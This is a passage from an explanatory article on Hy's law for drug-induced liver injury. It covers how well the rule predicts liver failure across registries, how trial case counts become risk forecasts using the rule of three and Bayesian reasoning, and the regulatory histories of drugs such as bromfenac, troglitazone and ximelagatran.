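The Spanish group later asked which version of the rule works best. In *Use of Hy's law and a new composite algorithm* (2014), Mercedes Robles-Diaz and her colleagues examined 771 patients who had 805 episodes of DILI between 1994 and 2012. Their outcome was acute liver failure, which occurred in 32 patients. In acute liver failure, a previously healthy liver stops making enough clotting factors and the patient becomes confused or comatose. This outcome is broader than FDA's "severe DILI" because it includes patients who recover without a transplant.

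The team compared three ways of defining hepatocellular injury, each combined with bilirubin above 2 times ULN. One was simply ALT above 3 times ULN, and another was an R value of 5 or more. The third, called nR, replaces ALT in the R formula with AST if AST is the higher multiple of ULN. They also built a stricter algorithm, which flags a patient in either of two situations:

- AST is above 17.3 times ULN and bilirubin is above 6.6 times ULN.
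- AST is 17.3 times ULN or lower, but is more than 1.5 times as high as ALT.

The last column of the table is an estimate from the published percentages and the 32 cases of liver failure.

| Rule, applied when doctors first recognised the injury | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged patients who developed liver failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALT above 3 times ULN | 90% | 44% | about 7% |
| R of 5 or more | 83% | 67% | about 10% |
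| nR of 5 or more | 90% | 63% | about 10% |
| Composite algorithm | 80% | 82% | about 16% |

The team preferred nR for its balance of sensitivity and specificity. It identified about two more of the 32 patients with liver failure than R did, but it also produced more false alarms. The composite algorithm performed better still in these patients, but the team had chosen its thresholds to fit them. When Lo Re applied it to patients in California, its specificity was 99 percent, but it identified only three of the 22 people who developed liver failure.

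The Spanish data also cast doubt on FDA's requirement that ALP not be substantially raised. Robles-Díaz, Medina-Caliz and colleagues (2016) point out in *Biomarkers in DILI* that patients with ALP above 2 times ULN were no less likely to develop liver failure.

The US Drug-Induced Liver Injury Network (DILIN), a group of hospitals that enrols and follows patients, has since tested the same requirement. *Refinement of Hy Law Using the Drug-Induced Liver Injury Network Database* covers drugs with at least ten confirmed cases of drug-induced liver injury with jaundice. The investigators used four methods to divide the jaundiced patients into those with hepatocellular injury and those with cholestatic or mixed injury. They counted only deaths and transplants that reviewers attributed to the liver injury.

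| Definition of hepatocellular injury | Died or needed a transplant: hepatocellular | Died or needed a transplant: cholestatic or mixed |
|---|---|---|
| R of 5 or more, first results | 11.1% | 2.0% |
| R of 5 or more, peak results | 10.3% | 1.6% |
| FDA-associated criteria, first results | 7.9% | 3.9% |
| FDA-associated criteria, peak results | 7.9% | 3.0% |

The FDA-associated criteria replace the R value with a fixed ALP limit of 2 times ULN. Patients classified as having hepatocellular injury by their first R value were more than five times as likely as the others to die or need a transplant, compared with twice as likely under the FDA-associated criteria. This is probably because a fixed ALP limit misclassifies some patients, as the amoxicillin-clavulanate cases showed. The one-in-ten ratio therefore fits cases defined by R better than it fits the cases on FDA's suggested list.

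Neither definition covers every death. *A new framework for advancing in drug‐induced liver injury research* describes a European registry in which three patients died of liver injury within six months. Two of them had cholestatic injury.

### Why one study finds 2 percent and another 17

Lo Re and his colleagues looked outside specialist hospitals, using 2004 to 2010 records from Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which provides both insurance and medical care. Among about 5.5 million members, they found 15,353 people with suspected DILI and no earlier diagnosis of chronic liver disease. Liver specialists reviewed hospital records to confirm acute liver failure. At diagnosis, the Hy's law thresholds had a sensitivity of 68 percent and a specificity of 92 percent for acute liver failure, but a positive predictive value of only 2 percent.

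The 2 percent positive predictive value that Lo Re reports is low partly because liver failure was rare. Only 22 of the 15,353 patients developed it, about 1 in 700. At that rate, about 14 of every 10,000 patients would develop it, and the rule would flag 10 of them. It would also wrongly flag 8 percent of the other 9,986, or about 800 people. So a little over 1 percent of the flagged patients would develop liver failure, close to the reported 2 percent. If 4 percent of patients developed liver failure, as in the Spanish study, a rule with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a positive predictive value of about 27 percent.

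This does not explain why a jaundiced patient in California should be less likely to die than one in Spain. The most likely reason is that the flagged patients in Spain were sicker. A health system's records include people whose bilirubin barely passed the threshold and then fell, and registries seldom include such people. Some of the suspected cases probably also had a cause other than a drug. Missed cases of liver failure are a less plausible explanation. The specialists reviewed only patients whose bilirubin reached 5 milligrams per decilitre, so they could have missed some cases. But roughly a thousand people met the Hy's law thresholds and 15 of them developed liver failure, so the study would have had to miss about 85 others for the rate to reach one in ten.

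DILIN, by contrast, enrols many very sick people. Fifty-five percent of its patients were in hospital, had severe injury, died, or received a transplant, according to figures from Ortega-Alonso and colleagues.

Patients at a university hospital in Munich did worse again. Weber, Mircheva and colleagues (2026), in *Aspartate aminotransferase and model for end-stage liver disease reliably predict mortality*, followed 268 people with DILI, of whom 10 died and 18 received transplants. They applied the usual Hy's law thresholds, but with ALT alone and no limit on ALP. Of the 153 patients who met it, 26 died or needed a transplant, or 17 percent. With nR, the figure was 25 of 125, or 20 percent. (The published table gives 28 percent for Hy's law and 17 percent for the composite algorithm, but the patient counts show that these two values have changed places.)

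Many of the Munich patients were already close to death when they entered the study. Of the 40 who developed acute liver failure, 24 already had it when doctors first recognised the drug injury. The median bilirubin on entry was 14.5 milligrams per decilitre in those who died or needed a transplant and 2.7 in the rest. The Hy's law threshold is about 2, far below the level at which most of the deaths occurred.

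Death rates can also be low among hospital patients. In *Alanine Aminotransferase and Bilirubin Dynamic Evolution Pattern as a Novel Model*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied 604 patients at a Beijing hospital, half of whom had taken only herbal products or dietary supplements. Of the 604, 449 had ALT of at least 3 times ULN and bilirubin of at least 2.5 times ULN at some point. Eleven of those 449 (2.4 percent) died of liver injury or received a transplant.

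All 11 patients who died or needed a transplant were among the 221 whose ALT and bilirubin peaked at least three days apart, and none were among the 228 whose peaks came closer together. Bilirubin that keeps rising after ALT starts to fall may mean that the surviving liver cells are not recovering. Doctors can recognise this pattern only after both peaks have passed, so it is less useful as an early warning. But it suggests that some patients who meet the Hy's law thresholds have a brief disturbance, which patients usually survive, while others have a more dangerous decline.

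Other measurements predict better for an individual patient. The MELD score, for example, combines bilirubin, clotting time and a test of kidney function. In Munich, a score of 20 or more had a sensitivity of 88 percent and a specificity of 81 percent for death or transplant, and about 36 percent of the patients with such a score died or needed a transplant. MELD predicts better partly because slow clotting is itself a sign that the liver is failing.

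Lo Re's team built a score for an earlier stage, using bilirubin and the count of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. An extra milligram per decilitre of bilirubin raises the score about as much as a drop of 28 billion platelets per litre. At the chosen cut-off, the score identified 20 of the 22 patients who developed liver failure, with a specificity of 76 percent. But it would flag nearly 200 patients for each one who developed liver failure. The score may help doctors decide whom to watch, but it flags too many patients to replace Hy's law as a sign that a drug is dangerous.

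### Transplants, other causes of death and better care

Studies of DILI usually count a transplant as a death. This is reasonable because surgeons reserve emergency transplants for people they expect to die. Some recipients might have recovered without one, so this method may overstate how often the injury is fatal, but leaving transplants out would understate it by more. In Munich, 10.4 percent of all patients died or received a transplant, but only 3.7 percent died.

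Counting deaths but not transplants can also distort comparisons between groups. Stephens, Robles-Diaz and colleagues (2021) analysed 843 patients in the Spanish registry up to 2018 in *Comprehensive analysis and insights gained from long-term experience*. Among those with hepatocellular injury, 7.2 percent of patients aged 65 or over died of liver injury, compared with 1.6 percent of those aged 45 or younger. But seven of the 182 younger patients received transplants, compared with two of the 125 older ones, probably because of age limits on transplantation. With transplants included, the figures are 8.8 percent for the older group and 5.5 percent for the younger, a smaller difference. In DILIN, older patients did no worse than younger ones.

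Investigators also have to decide whether the liver injury caused a death. In an early group of 660 DILIN patients described in *CSH guidelines for the diagnosis and treatment of drug-induced liver injury*, 30 received transplants and 32 died within six months, but severe liver injury directly caused only about 53 percent of the deaths. Transplants and deaths from any cause together made up 9.4 percent of the patients, or about 7 percent if only the liver deaths are counted with the transplants.

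Better treatment should reduce the progression fraction. Devarbhavi and Andrade report that liver failure from drugs has become less common over the past decade or two and that outcomes have improved, which specialists attribute to advances in intensive care. But survival without a transplant seems to have improved only modestly. In American studies of patients who already had acute liver failure from drugs, it was 27 percent for 1998 to 2007 and 30 percent for 1998 to 2018. Frequent blood tests also lower the progression fraction, because they identify mildly jaundiced people who would once have recovered without a diagnosis.

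### One drug at a time

Even within a single registry, the fraction differs greatly between drugs. The 2021 Spanish analysis counted deaths and transplants among patients who met Hy's law by nR:

| Drug | Hy's law cases | Deaths or transplants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin-clavulanate | 54 | 3 | 5.6% |
| Tuberculosis drugs in combination | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| Flutamide, a prostate cancer drug | 12 | 4 | 33% |
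| Isoniazid alone | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Ibuprofen | 6 | 2 | 33% |

Together, these drugs caused 100 cases and 13 deaths or transplants. The average of 13 percent is close to Zimmerman's lower figure, but it doesn't describe any drug in the table. It also depends on how many patients took each drug. Without flutamide, the average would fall to 10 percent, even though the rates for the other four drugs would be the same.

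Some of the variation is due to chance. If the true fatality rate for isoniazid jaundice were 10 percent, as Zimmerman estimated, there would be a 28 percent chance that all 12 patients survived without a transplant, so the Spanish result does not show that he was wrong. Most of the Spanish patients had taken isoniazid to prevent tuberculosis, so they may also have been healthier than people taking several drugs to treat it.

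Chance is a less convincing explanation for the gap between flutamide and amoxicillin-clavulanate. If their true fractions were equal, flutamide would do this much worse only about 2 percent of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the two drugs were picked for being far apart in the table. But DILIN also found large differences between drugs. Drugs that frequently caused hepatocellular injury generally had death or transplant rates of at least 10 percent in jaundiced patients, while every drug that typically caused cholestatic or mixed injury had a lower rate. A few drugs caused hepatocellular injury with jaundice but few deaths.

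Anabolic steroids, which some bodybuilders take, may be an example. In a case series in *Androgenic anabolic steroid-induced liver injury*, 17 of the 34 patients with enough data met Hy's law, and none died or needed a transplant. This is probably because these steroids interfere with bile excretion, so a patient can become deeply jaundiced without losing many liver cells. The article concludes that the outlook is excellent, which seems too strong. Even if 10 percent of such patients died or needed a transplant, there would be about a 17 percent chance of seeing no such outcomes among 17 patients. British records the article also cites include four deaths among 61 reported cases.

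The risk of death also depends on the patient's health before treatment. In DILIN, 16 percent of 89 patients with existing chronic liver disease died, compared with 5.2 percent of 800 without it. The same drug could therefore have a higher progression fraction in elderly patients with damaged livers than in healthy young adults.

The one-in-ten figure is best understood as an average over the drugs and patients that specialist registries happen to contain. It has been fairly stable because those registries enrol similarly sick people and include many of the same drugs. It is a reasonable first guess for a new drug, but the true fraction could plausibly be anywhere from a few percent to a third. A single trial has too few Hy's law cases to narrow that range much. Even if a third of a drug's Hy's law cases were fatal or required a transplant, there would be a 44 percent chance that two such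 patients would both recover.

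## Turning a count of cases into a forecast

To forecast how often a drug will cause severe DILI, reviewers multiply the rate of Hy's law cases by the progression fraction. The fraction varies widely between drugs, and the rate comes from a trial that may have had two cases or none. Three hypothetical trials show how much uncertainty this leaves.

### No cases in 3,000 people

Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug and none becomes a Hy's law case. The drug could still cause cases that the trial missed by luck. By the binomial distribution, the chance that n people produce none is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now each person's chance of becoming a case. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set that chance to 5 percent:

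(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting a series of operations without complications, provided the series has more than 30 patients. With 30 patients, the exact answer is 9.5 percent and the rule gives 10 percent. With 3,000, the difference is negligible. The same arithmetic works for any independent trials, including queries to an AI model.

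The upper bound for the invented trial is 3/3,000, or 1 case per 1,000 people. If one case in ten is fatal or requires a transplant, the upper bound on severe DILI is 1 in 10,000. FDA does this calculation in its 2009 guidance.

The calculation assumes that exactly one in ten Hy's law cases progresses to severe injury. Elsewhere in the same guidance, FDA describes the rate of severe DILI as "at least" one-tenth of the rate of Hy's law cases. If one in ten is a minimum, the calculation can't give an upper limit on the rate of severe injury. If one third of cases progressed, the same trial would be compatible with 1 severe injury in 3,000 people.

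### Two cases in 1,200 people

Suppose 1,200 people take a different drug and two become Hy's law cases. That is 1 case per 600 people, so the central forecast is 1 severe injury per 6,000.

Two is a small count, and an identical trial might easily have had no cases or five. The Poisson distribution, which closely approximates the binomial for rare events, gives the range of rates that fit the result. The lower limit is an average of 0.24 cases per trial, at which two or more cases would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. The upper limit is an average of 7.2, at which two or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. Dividing both limits by 1,200 and multiplying by one-tenth gives a forecast between about 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 1,700.

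FDA forecast 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 for the painkiller bromfenac from almost the same numbers, a much narrower range than two cases can support. The interval shrinks quickly as cases accumulate:

| Cases seen | 95% interval for the average number | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 30 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 7 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 4 |

These intervals account only for chance variation in the number of cases. The next table applies three progression fractions to the trial with two cases in 1,200 people.

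| Progression fraction | Lower limit | Central forecast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 in 165,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,500 |
| 10% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 33% | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 500 |

The forecast varies more than 300-fold between its lowest and highest values. This overstates the uncertainty, because the count and the fraction would both have to be at their extremes in the same direction. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the same objection to the rule of three, because multiplying several 95 percent bounds gives a result far more pessimistic than 95 percent. If the range of 3 to 33 percent for the fraction is a 95 percent interval, and the two errors are independent, combining them on a logarithmic scale gives a forecast of roughly 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 1,000.

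A larger trial would reduce only the uncertainty in the rate of cases. With ten cases in 6,000 people, that rate would be uncertain by a factor of four, but the fraction would still be uncertain by a factor of eleven. Once a trial has about five cases, learning more about the fraction would improve the forecast more than finding more cases.

### When the comparison group also has cases

In the third invented trial, 3,000 people take the drug and 3,000 take a placebo. Reviewers find six apparent Hy's law cases in the drug group and two in the placebo group. The placebo cannot have injured anyone's liver, so those two cases must have had another cause, such as a virus that the tests missed. About two of the six cases in the drug group probably had similar causes.

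Subtracting the background leaves four cases per 3,000, or 1 in 750, which gives a forecast of 1 severe injury per 7,500 people. Without the subtraction, the forecast would be 1 in 5,000.

Subtracting the placebo count also adds uncertainty, because that count varies by chance too. If the drug were harmless, each of the eight cases would be equally likely to fall in either group, and six or more would fall in the drug group about 14 percent of the time. A 95 percent interval for the excess runs from below zero to about 11 cases per 3,000. The trial is compatible with both a harmless drug and one that causes severe injury in about 1 in 2,700 users.

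Reviewers have to judge both groups by the same standard, preferably without knowing who took the drug. If they investigate each case in the drug group and discard those with another cause, but count every abnormality in the placebo group, they will subtract the background twice and make the drug look safer than it is.

Real trials can give an excess of zero or less. In a trial of nintedanib, a treatment for lung scarring, one of 332 patients on the drug and one of 331 on placebo met the criteria for Hy's law, according to *Safety and tolerability of nintedanib*. Both recovered after stopping treatment. The excess is zero, but 14.2 percent of the nintedanib group had aminotransferase levels of at least 3 times ULN, compared with 1.8 percent on placebo. The drug was clearly affecting the liver, but the trial was too small to show how often this would lead to jaundice.

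*Safety and efficacy of pyronaridine–artesunate paediatric granules* reports potential Hy's law cases in 2 of 650 children who took this malaria treatment and 3 of 349 who took another one. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a negative number, which can't be the rate of an injury the drug causes. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Because the comparison group took an active medicine, subtracting its rate could also remove harm that both medicines cause.

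### Why two cases mean so much more than one

A drug that causes Hy's law cases in 1 user in 1,000 will produce three on average in a trial of 3,000 people. The chance of no cases is 5 percent and the chance of exactly one is 15 percent, which leaves an 80 percent chance of at least two. In a trial of 1,000 people, the chance of at least one case falls from 95 percent to 63 percent, and the chance of at least two falls from 80 percent to 26 percent.

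Drugs with a high progression fraction give less warning. Suppose a drug kills 1 user in 10,000, and a third of its Hy's law cases are fatal. It then causes only 3 Hy's law cases per 10,000 users, and a trial of 3,000 people has a 59 percent chance of seeing at least one and a 23 percent chance of seeing at least two.

FDA calls one Hy's law case "worrisome" and two "highly predictive" of severe DILI in a larger population. It bases this mostly on experience, since in 2009 it knew of no drug that had produced a Hy's law signal and then proved safe in wide use. Probability also explains why the second case should matter so much, because reviewers can mistake one patient's undiagnosed hepatitis for a drug injury but are much less likely to make such a mistake twice in one trial.

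Bayes' rule updates the odds that a drug is dangerous by multiplying the odds before the trial by how much more likely the trial's result is with a dangerous drug than with a safe one. As an illustration, suppose that a dangerous drug produces 1 confirmed case per 1,000 people, and that reviewers wrongly confirm 1 case per 20,000 people taking a safe drug. In a trial of 1,000 people, the chance of exactly one confirmed case is 37 percent with the dangerous drug and 4.8 percent with the safe one, a ratio of about 8. For exactly two cases, the chances are 18 percent and 0.12 percent, a ratio of about 155.

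If reviewers thought beforehand that the drug had a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, the odds were 1 to 9. One case changes them to about 8 to 9, or 46 percent. Two cases change them to 155 to 9, or 95 percent. The table gives the results for other starting points:

| Chance of danger before the trial | After no cases | After one case | After two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% | 14% | 76% |
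| 10% | 4% | 46% | 95% |
| 30% | 14% | 77% | 98% |

The 30 percent row might suit a drug that raises aminotransferases more often than placebo does, and the 2 percent row might suit a drug that does not. This is one way to explain why FDA wants to see more aminotransferase rises on the drug than on placebo before it treats a jaundiced patient as a Hy's law signal.

The conclusion depends on how carefully reviewers exclude other causes. If they wrongly confirmed 1 case per 2,000 people on a safe drug, two cases would raise a 10 percent suspicion to only 21 percent. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. If two patients at the same clinic caught the same virus, wrongly blaming the drug for both cases would be closer to one mistake than two.

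Trial size also matters. With the original error rate and a 10 percent starting probability, two cases among 3,000 people give a probability of 72 percent, not 95 percent, because a larger trial has more opportunities for mistakes and a dangerous drug should have produced about three cases. Part of this drop comes from assuming that all dangerous drugs cause cases at the same rate. A fuller calculation would allow for the possibility that a drug causing 1 case per 3,000 people might also be dangerous. Even so, two cases are stronger evidence in a trial of 1,000 people than in a trial of 10,000.

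### Prior beliefs and cautious numbers

Prior beliefs have an even greater effect on how a count of zero is interpreted. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) used a beta distribution to describe the unknown rate in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. This distribution is a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1, with parameters *a* and *b*. The prior is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* events in *a* + *b* people. After *n* more people with no events, the parameters become *a* and *b* + *n*.

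With a = b = 1, every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely beforehand, and the 95 percent bound is about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three. With a = b = 0.5, another common choice meant to express no prior knowledge, the bound for 3,000 people falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,560. Both choices are unrealistic because, before any data are seen, they give even odds that the drug injures more than half of its users.

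Winkler and his co-authors preferred to use what people already know. In their example, an old X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and 167 patients have received a new agent without one. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent on the new agent's risk, twelve times the risk of the old agent. Winkler and his co-authors instead assumed that the new agent would on average be as risky as the old one, with a 95 percent chance of being less than five times as risky. After the 167 patients, their upper bound was 0.11 percent and their average estimate was 0.022 percent.

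That is a large improvement from 167 patients, and most of it comes from the shape of the prior. The fitted curve has a = 0.042, which implies a 50% chance that the new agent's risk is below 1 in 100 million. Few radiologists would have given that estimate if asked. A company that wanted a low forecast for its drug could get one the same way, so anyone who uses an informative prior should check everything it implies, not just the two or three values used to fit it.

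Their warning about deliberate caution is more persuasive. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 negative results. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Treating this upper bound as the actual rate overstated the test's errors and so made the disorder seem less likely, with a chance of about 2 percent. Winkler and colleagues got about 5 percent using their average estimate of the false-positive rate.

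Reviewers of Hy's law cases could make the same mistake. If none of 3,000 placebo patients looks like a case, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 per 1,000 on the rate of false cases, which is also the rate assumed above for a dangerous drug. A reviewer who treated this bound as the actual rate would conclude that two cases were as likely with a safe drug as with a dangerous one, and would ignore them.

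### What a finding of no cases assumes

The FDA applies the rule of three only when participants are "well observed", so the n in 3/n should include only people in whom a case could have developed and been found.

One requirement is that participants take the drug long enough for an injury to appear. Suppose a drug injures the liver only after three months, and only 1,000 of the 3,000 participants take it for that long. The other 2,000 provide no information about the injury, so the bounds are 3 cases per 1,000 people and about 1 severe injury per 3,300. FDA asks companies to report liver problems per year of treatment as well as per person, and suggests a separate analysis of people treated for at least a minimum period, such as a month.

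The forecast also depends on future users resembling the trial's participants. If only 150 of the 3,000 people are over 75, the upper bound for that age group is 1 case per 50, or 1 severe injury per 500. People with chronic liver disease, who died more often in the American registry, may be missing from the trial altogether.

Long follow-up can make this problem worse. *Integrated long-term safety of 10-year ozanimod treatment* reports no Hy's law cases among 3,360 patients who had liver tests in extension trials for ulcerative colitis and multiple sclerosis. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 case per 1,120 people, or about 1 severe injury per 11,000. But extension trials generally enrol people who completed an earlier trial, and anyone who stopped the drug because of a liver injury would be unlikely to join. The bound therefore applies best to people who have tolerated the drug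 for some time.

Doctors must also test often enough to find the cases. If testing found only half of them, 3,000 participants would provide only as much evidence as 1,500 would if every case were found. But frequent testing can also prevent cases, because some patients then stop the drug before they become jaundiced.

Tolvaptan, a treatment for an inherited kidney disease, may be an example. Doctors tested patients' livers every four months in its first main trial and initially every six months in the extension, according to *Liver safety of tolvaptan in patients with autosomal dominant polycystic kidney disease*. Three patients became Hy's law cases. In the next trial, doctors tested patients monthly. *Five years of post-marketing liver safety data* reports that 5.6 percent of the tolvaptan group in that trial had ALT above 3 times ULN, compared with 4.4 percent in the first trial, but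 none became Hy's law cases. The drug was still injuring livers at least as often. Stopping it earlier may have prevented jaundice, though the drop from three cases to none could also be luck. The second trial is weak evidence about patients whose doctors rarely test them.

### How stopping early changes the forecast

Stopping the drug promptly can also save patients who have already become jaundiced. Outside a trial, a patient might keep taking the drug until they felt seriously ill, so a smaller share of Hy's law cases will die or need a transplant in a trial than outside one.

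Suppose that if 40,000 people took a drug under ordinary care, 40 would become Hy's law cases and four of those would die. The progression fraction would be 10 percent and the death rate 1 in 10,000. In a closely monitored trial of the same size, doctors stop the drug early enough that 20 of the 40 patients never become jaundiced. One of the other 20 dies, so the trial's progression fraction is 5 percent.

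An analyst who applied the usual one-in-ten ratio to the trial's 20 cases would forecast 1 death per 20,000 users, half the rate under ordinary care. Using the trial's own fraction would give 1 in 40,000, a quarter of the true rate. Early stopping lowers both numbers in the formula, so reviewers should not take the survival of a trial's Hy's law patients as a sign that the drug has a low progression fraction. (The fraction need not always fall. If early stopping prevents mostly the slower injuries, the remaining cases will be the fast ones, which are harder to survive.)

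Studies of green tea extract provide some evidence that monitoring makes liver injuries less severe. People take the extract as a supplement, usually without blood tests. Younes, Aggett and colleagues (2018) reviewed trials of it for the European Food Safety Authority in *Scientific opinion on the safety of green tea catechins*. The trials mostly found mild liver effects, which doctors noticed early and halted by stopping the extract. Case reports from outside trials described more severe injuries. Younes and colleagues attributed the difference to monitoring. Some of it must also come from reporting, because a mild injury never leads to a case report if no blood test detects it.

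A forecast for ordinary use should therefore use the progression fraction from patients under ordinary care. The trial's fraction is appropriate only if future patients get the same tests equally often and their doctors stop the drug just as quickly.

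## What happened to drugs that gave the signal

In its 2009 guidance, FDA described five drugs that had produced Hy's law cases in trials, and newer drugs have since produced them too. The forecasts in the table were made by applying the one-in-ten ratio to the number of these cases in each drug's trials, which was only two or three for most drugs.

| Drug | Signal in trials | Forecast of severe DILI | Decision | Later outcome |
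|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilevalol | 2 cases in about 1,000 people | 1 in 5,000 | Not approved in the US | Fatal liver injury in Portugal |
| Tasosartan | 1 case | None | FDA asked for far more trial data | Company abandoned it |
| Bromfenac | 2 in 1,195 | 1 in 6,000 | Approved in 1997 for up to 10 days' use | Liver failure in about 1 in 10,000; withdrawn in 1998 |
| Troglitazone | 2 in 2,510 | 1 in 12,500 | Approved in 1997; monthly tests advised later | Many reports of liver failure; withdrawn in 2000 |
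| Ximelagatran | 13 unexplained cases in about 7,000 | 1 in 5,400 | Not marketed in the US; approved in 22 countries | Severe injury in a later trial; withdrawn in 2006 |
| Tolvaptan | 3 in 2,743 | 1 in 9,000 | Approved with compulsory monitoring | No death or transplant attributed to it in 10,879 patients |
| Tolebrutinib | 6 in about 2,700 | 1 in 4,500 | Refused in the US, approved in the EU | One death in trials; too early to judge wider use |
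| Avacopan | Liver toxicity | None | Approved in 2021 | 76 injuries and 8 deaths in FDA's 2026 warning |
| Admilparant | Some liver events and one death | None | Still in trials | Second large trial due in early 2027 |

The guidance gives a measured rate to compare with the forecast for only one of FDA's five examples, bromfenac. FDA also published its forecasts after it knew how each drug had turned out. The five histories are therefore better evidence that Hy's law cases identify dangerous drugs than that the one-in-ten ratio predicts rates accurately.

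### Refusing a drug or asking for a larger trial

Dilevalol was a beta blocker, a type of blood-pressure drug, and one of the molecular forms that make up an older drug, labetalol. Two Hy's law cases in about 1,000 people gave a forecast of one fatal liver injury per 5,000 people, and FDA did not approve the drug. A study of patients taking it in Portugal, where it was marketed, later found fatal liver injury. This confirmed that dilevalol was dangerous, but FDA's account doesn't give the number of Portuguese patients, so it can't be used to check the forecast rate.

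Tasosartan, another blood-pressure drug, produced a single case. FDA asked for a much larger set of trial data, and the company abandoned the drug instead. The request was reasonable after a single case, but meeting it would have been expensive. To show with 95 percent confidence that the drug caused fewer than 1 case per 1,000 people, the company would have needed about 4,700 people in total and no second case.

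Even that would have ruled out only a severe injury rate above 1 in 10,000, or 100 deaths and transplants per million users. This might not have been reassuring enough, because patients with high blood pressure had many other drugs to choose from. Nobody knows whether tasosartan would have caused liver failure.

### Ximelagatran and the discarded cases

Ximelagatran was a pill to prevent blood clots. In long-term trials, 7.6 percent of 6,948 patients had ALT above 3 times ULN, compared with 1.1 percent on warfarin, the standard treatment. Thirty-seven patients on ximelagatran also had bilirubin above 2 times ULN, as did 5 of 6,230 on the comparison treatment. Reviewers found no other explanation for at least 13 of the 37. Thirteen cases in 7,000 people give a forecast of about 1 in 5,400, which FDA rounded to 1 in 5,000.

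This forecast seems too low when checked against the comparison group. At that group's rate, about 6 of the 37 patients would have had combined elevations without ximelagatran, which leaves about 31 caused by the drug and gives a forecast of 1 in 2,200. Reviewers set aside as many as 24 patients because something else might have explained their results, four times the number expected from the comparison group. Many people with the heart-rhythm disorder these trials studied are old and have other illnesses, so a patient could have both a plausible alternative cause and an injury from the drug. By excluding everyone with another possible cause, reviewers probably excluded some real drug injuries.

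FDA attributed at least one death among the 7,000 patients to liver injury from ximelagatran and considered this further support for its forecast. One death is consistent with a rate of 1 in 5,400, but it would not be surprising at 1 in 2,200 either. Nine of the 37 patients died, mostly without clear evidence that liver injury was the cause. The only autopsy showed a small, crumbling liver, which suggested that many of its cells had died.

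Most patients tolerated ximelagatran well. In almost everyone whose ALT passed 3 times ULN, it later fell below 2 times ULN, including in those who kept taking the drug. Eighteen people restarted after their ALT returned to normal, and it rose again in only two of them. Short trials after joint replacement had found no more enzyme rises than with the comparison drugs, but severe liver injury then occurred in an orthopaedic trial that extended treatment to 35 days. In February 2006 the manufacturer withdrew ximelagatran everywhere and abandoned its plans to sell it in the United States.

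### Why a ten-day limit failed for bromfenac

Bromfenac, a painkiller of the same type as ibuprofen, showed little sign of liver damage in short trials. In longer arthritis trials, 2.8 percent of patients had ALT above 3 times ULN, compared with none on placebo, and two of 1,195 patients also had raised bilirubin. That gives a forecast of 1 in 6,000, within FDA's range of 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 for long-term use. Two cases among roughly 1,000 long-term users would explain the 1 in 5,000, but FDA gave no basis for the 1 in 10,000, which matches a later estimate of the actual rate.

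In July 1997 the FDA approved bromfenac for at most ten days at a time, and not for arthritis. The limit was medically sound, since every severe injury reported afterwards was in someone who had taken the drug for longer. But American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses not on its label, and they prescribed bromfenac for long periods to arthritis patients, whose pain lasted more than ten days.

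Within six months FDA had received reports of severe liver failure, including two cases that led to transplants. The agency and the manufacturer strengthened the label with a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, and wrote to doctors. The reports continued, and the manufacturer withdrew bromfenac, a painkiller with effective alternatives, in June 1998.

The later estimate of 1 in 10,000 is slightly lower than the forecast, but the two may not measure the same risk. The forecast applied to long-term users of bromfenac. If the estimate includes everyone who took the drug for a few days, it understates the danger to long-term users. The estimate also counts cases of acute liver failure, which some patients survive without a transplant.

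### Why monthly tests failed for troglitazone

None of the 2,510 people who took troglitazone in the trials before its approval had liver failure. Five had ALT above 30 times ULN, and two of them became jaundiced. Those two cases give a Hy's Law forecast of about 1 in 12,500, which is below FDA's stated range of 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 10,000.

The range also draws on a diabetes prevention trial that the US National Institutes of Health ran after approval. Of the 585 people who took troglitazone in that trial, two had ALT above 30 times ULN. One died of liver failure despite a transplant, and the other recovered. FDA did not show its calculation, but combining the two sets of patients roughly reproduces the range. One death among 3,095 people is about 1 in 3,000. If the patient who died was jaundiced, which is very likely, there were three Hy's law cases among the 3,095, which give a forecast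 of about 1 in 10,000. When FDA approved the drug in January 1997, reviewers had only the first two of these three Hy's law cases.

As reports of liver failure arrived, four letters between 1997 and 1999 urged doctors to test patients' livers monthly. The letters made little difference, and doctors did not test regularly.

Some patients would have been unprotected even if everyone had complied perfectly with testing. In 19 of 94 reported cases of liver failure, the patient went from normal test results to irreversible injury in less than a month. If an injury takes 12 days to become irreversible and tests are 30 days apart, the chance that a test falls within those 12 days is 40 percent, and a test on the last day might be too late. Patients would also have needed tests indefinitely, because the injuries began anywhere from 3 days to more than 2 years after the first dose.

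The manufacturer withdrew troglitazone in March 2000, once two similar drugs with little or no sign of liver toxicity were available.

### Tolvaptan and compulsory monitoring

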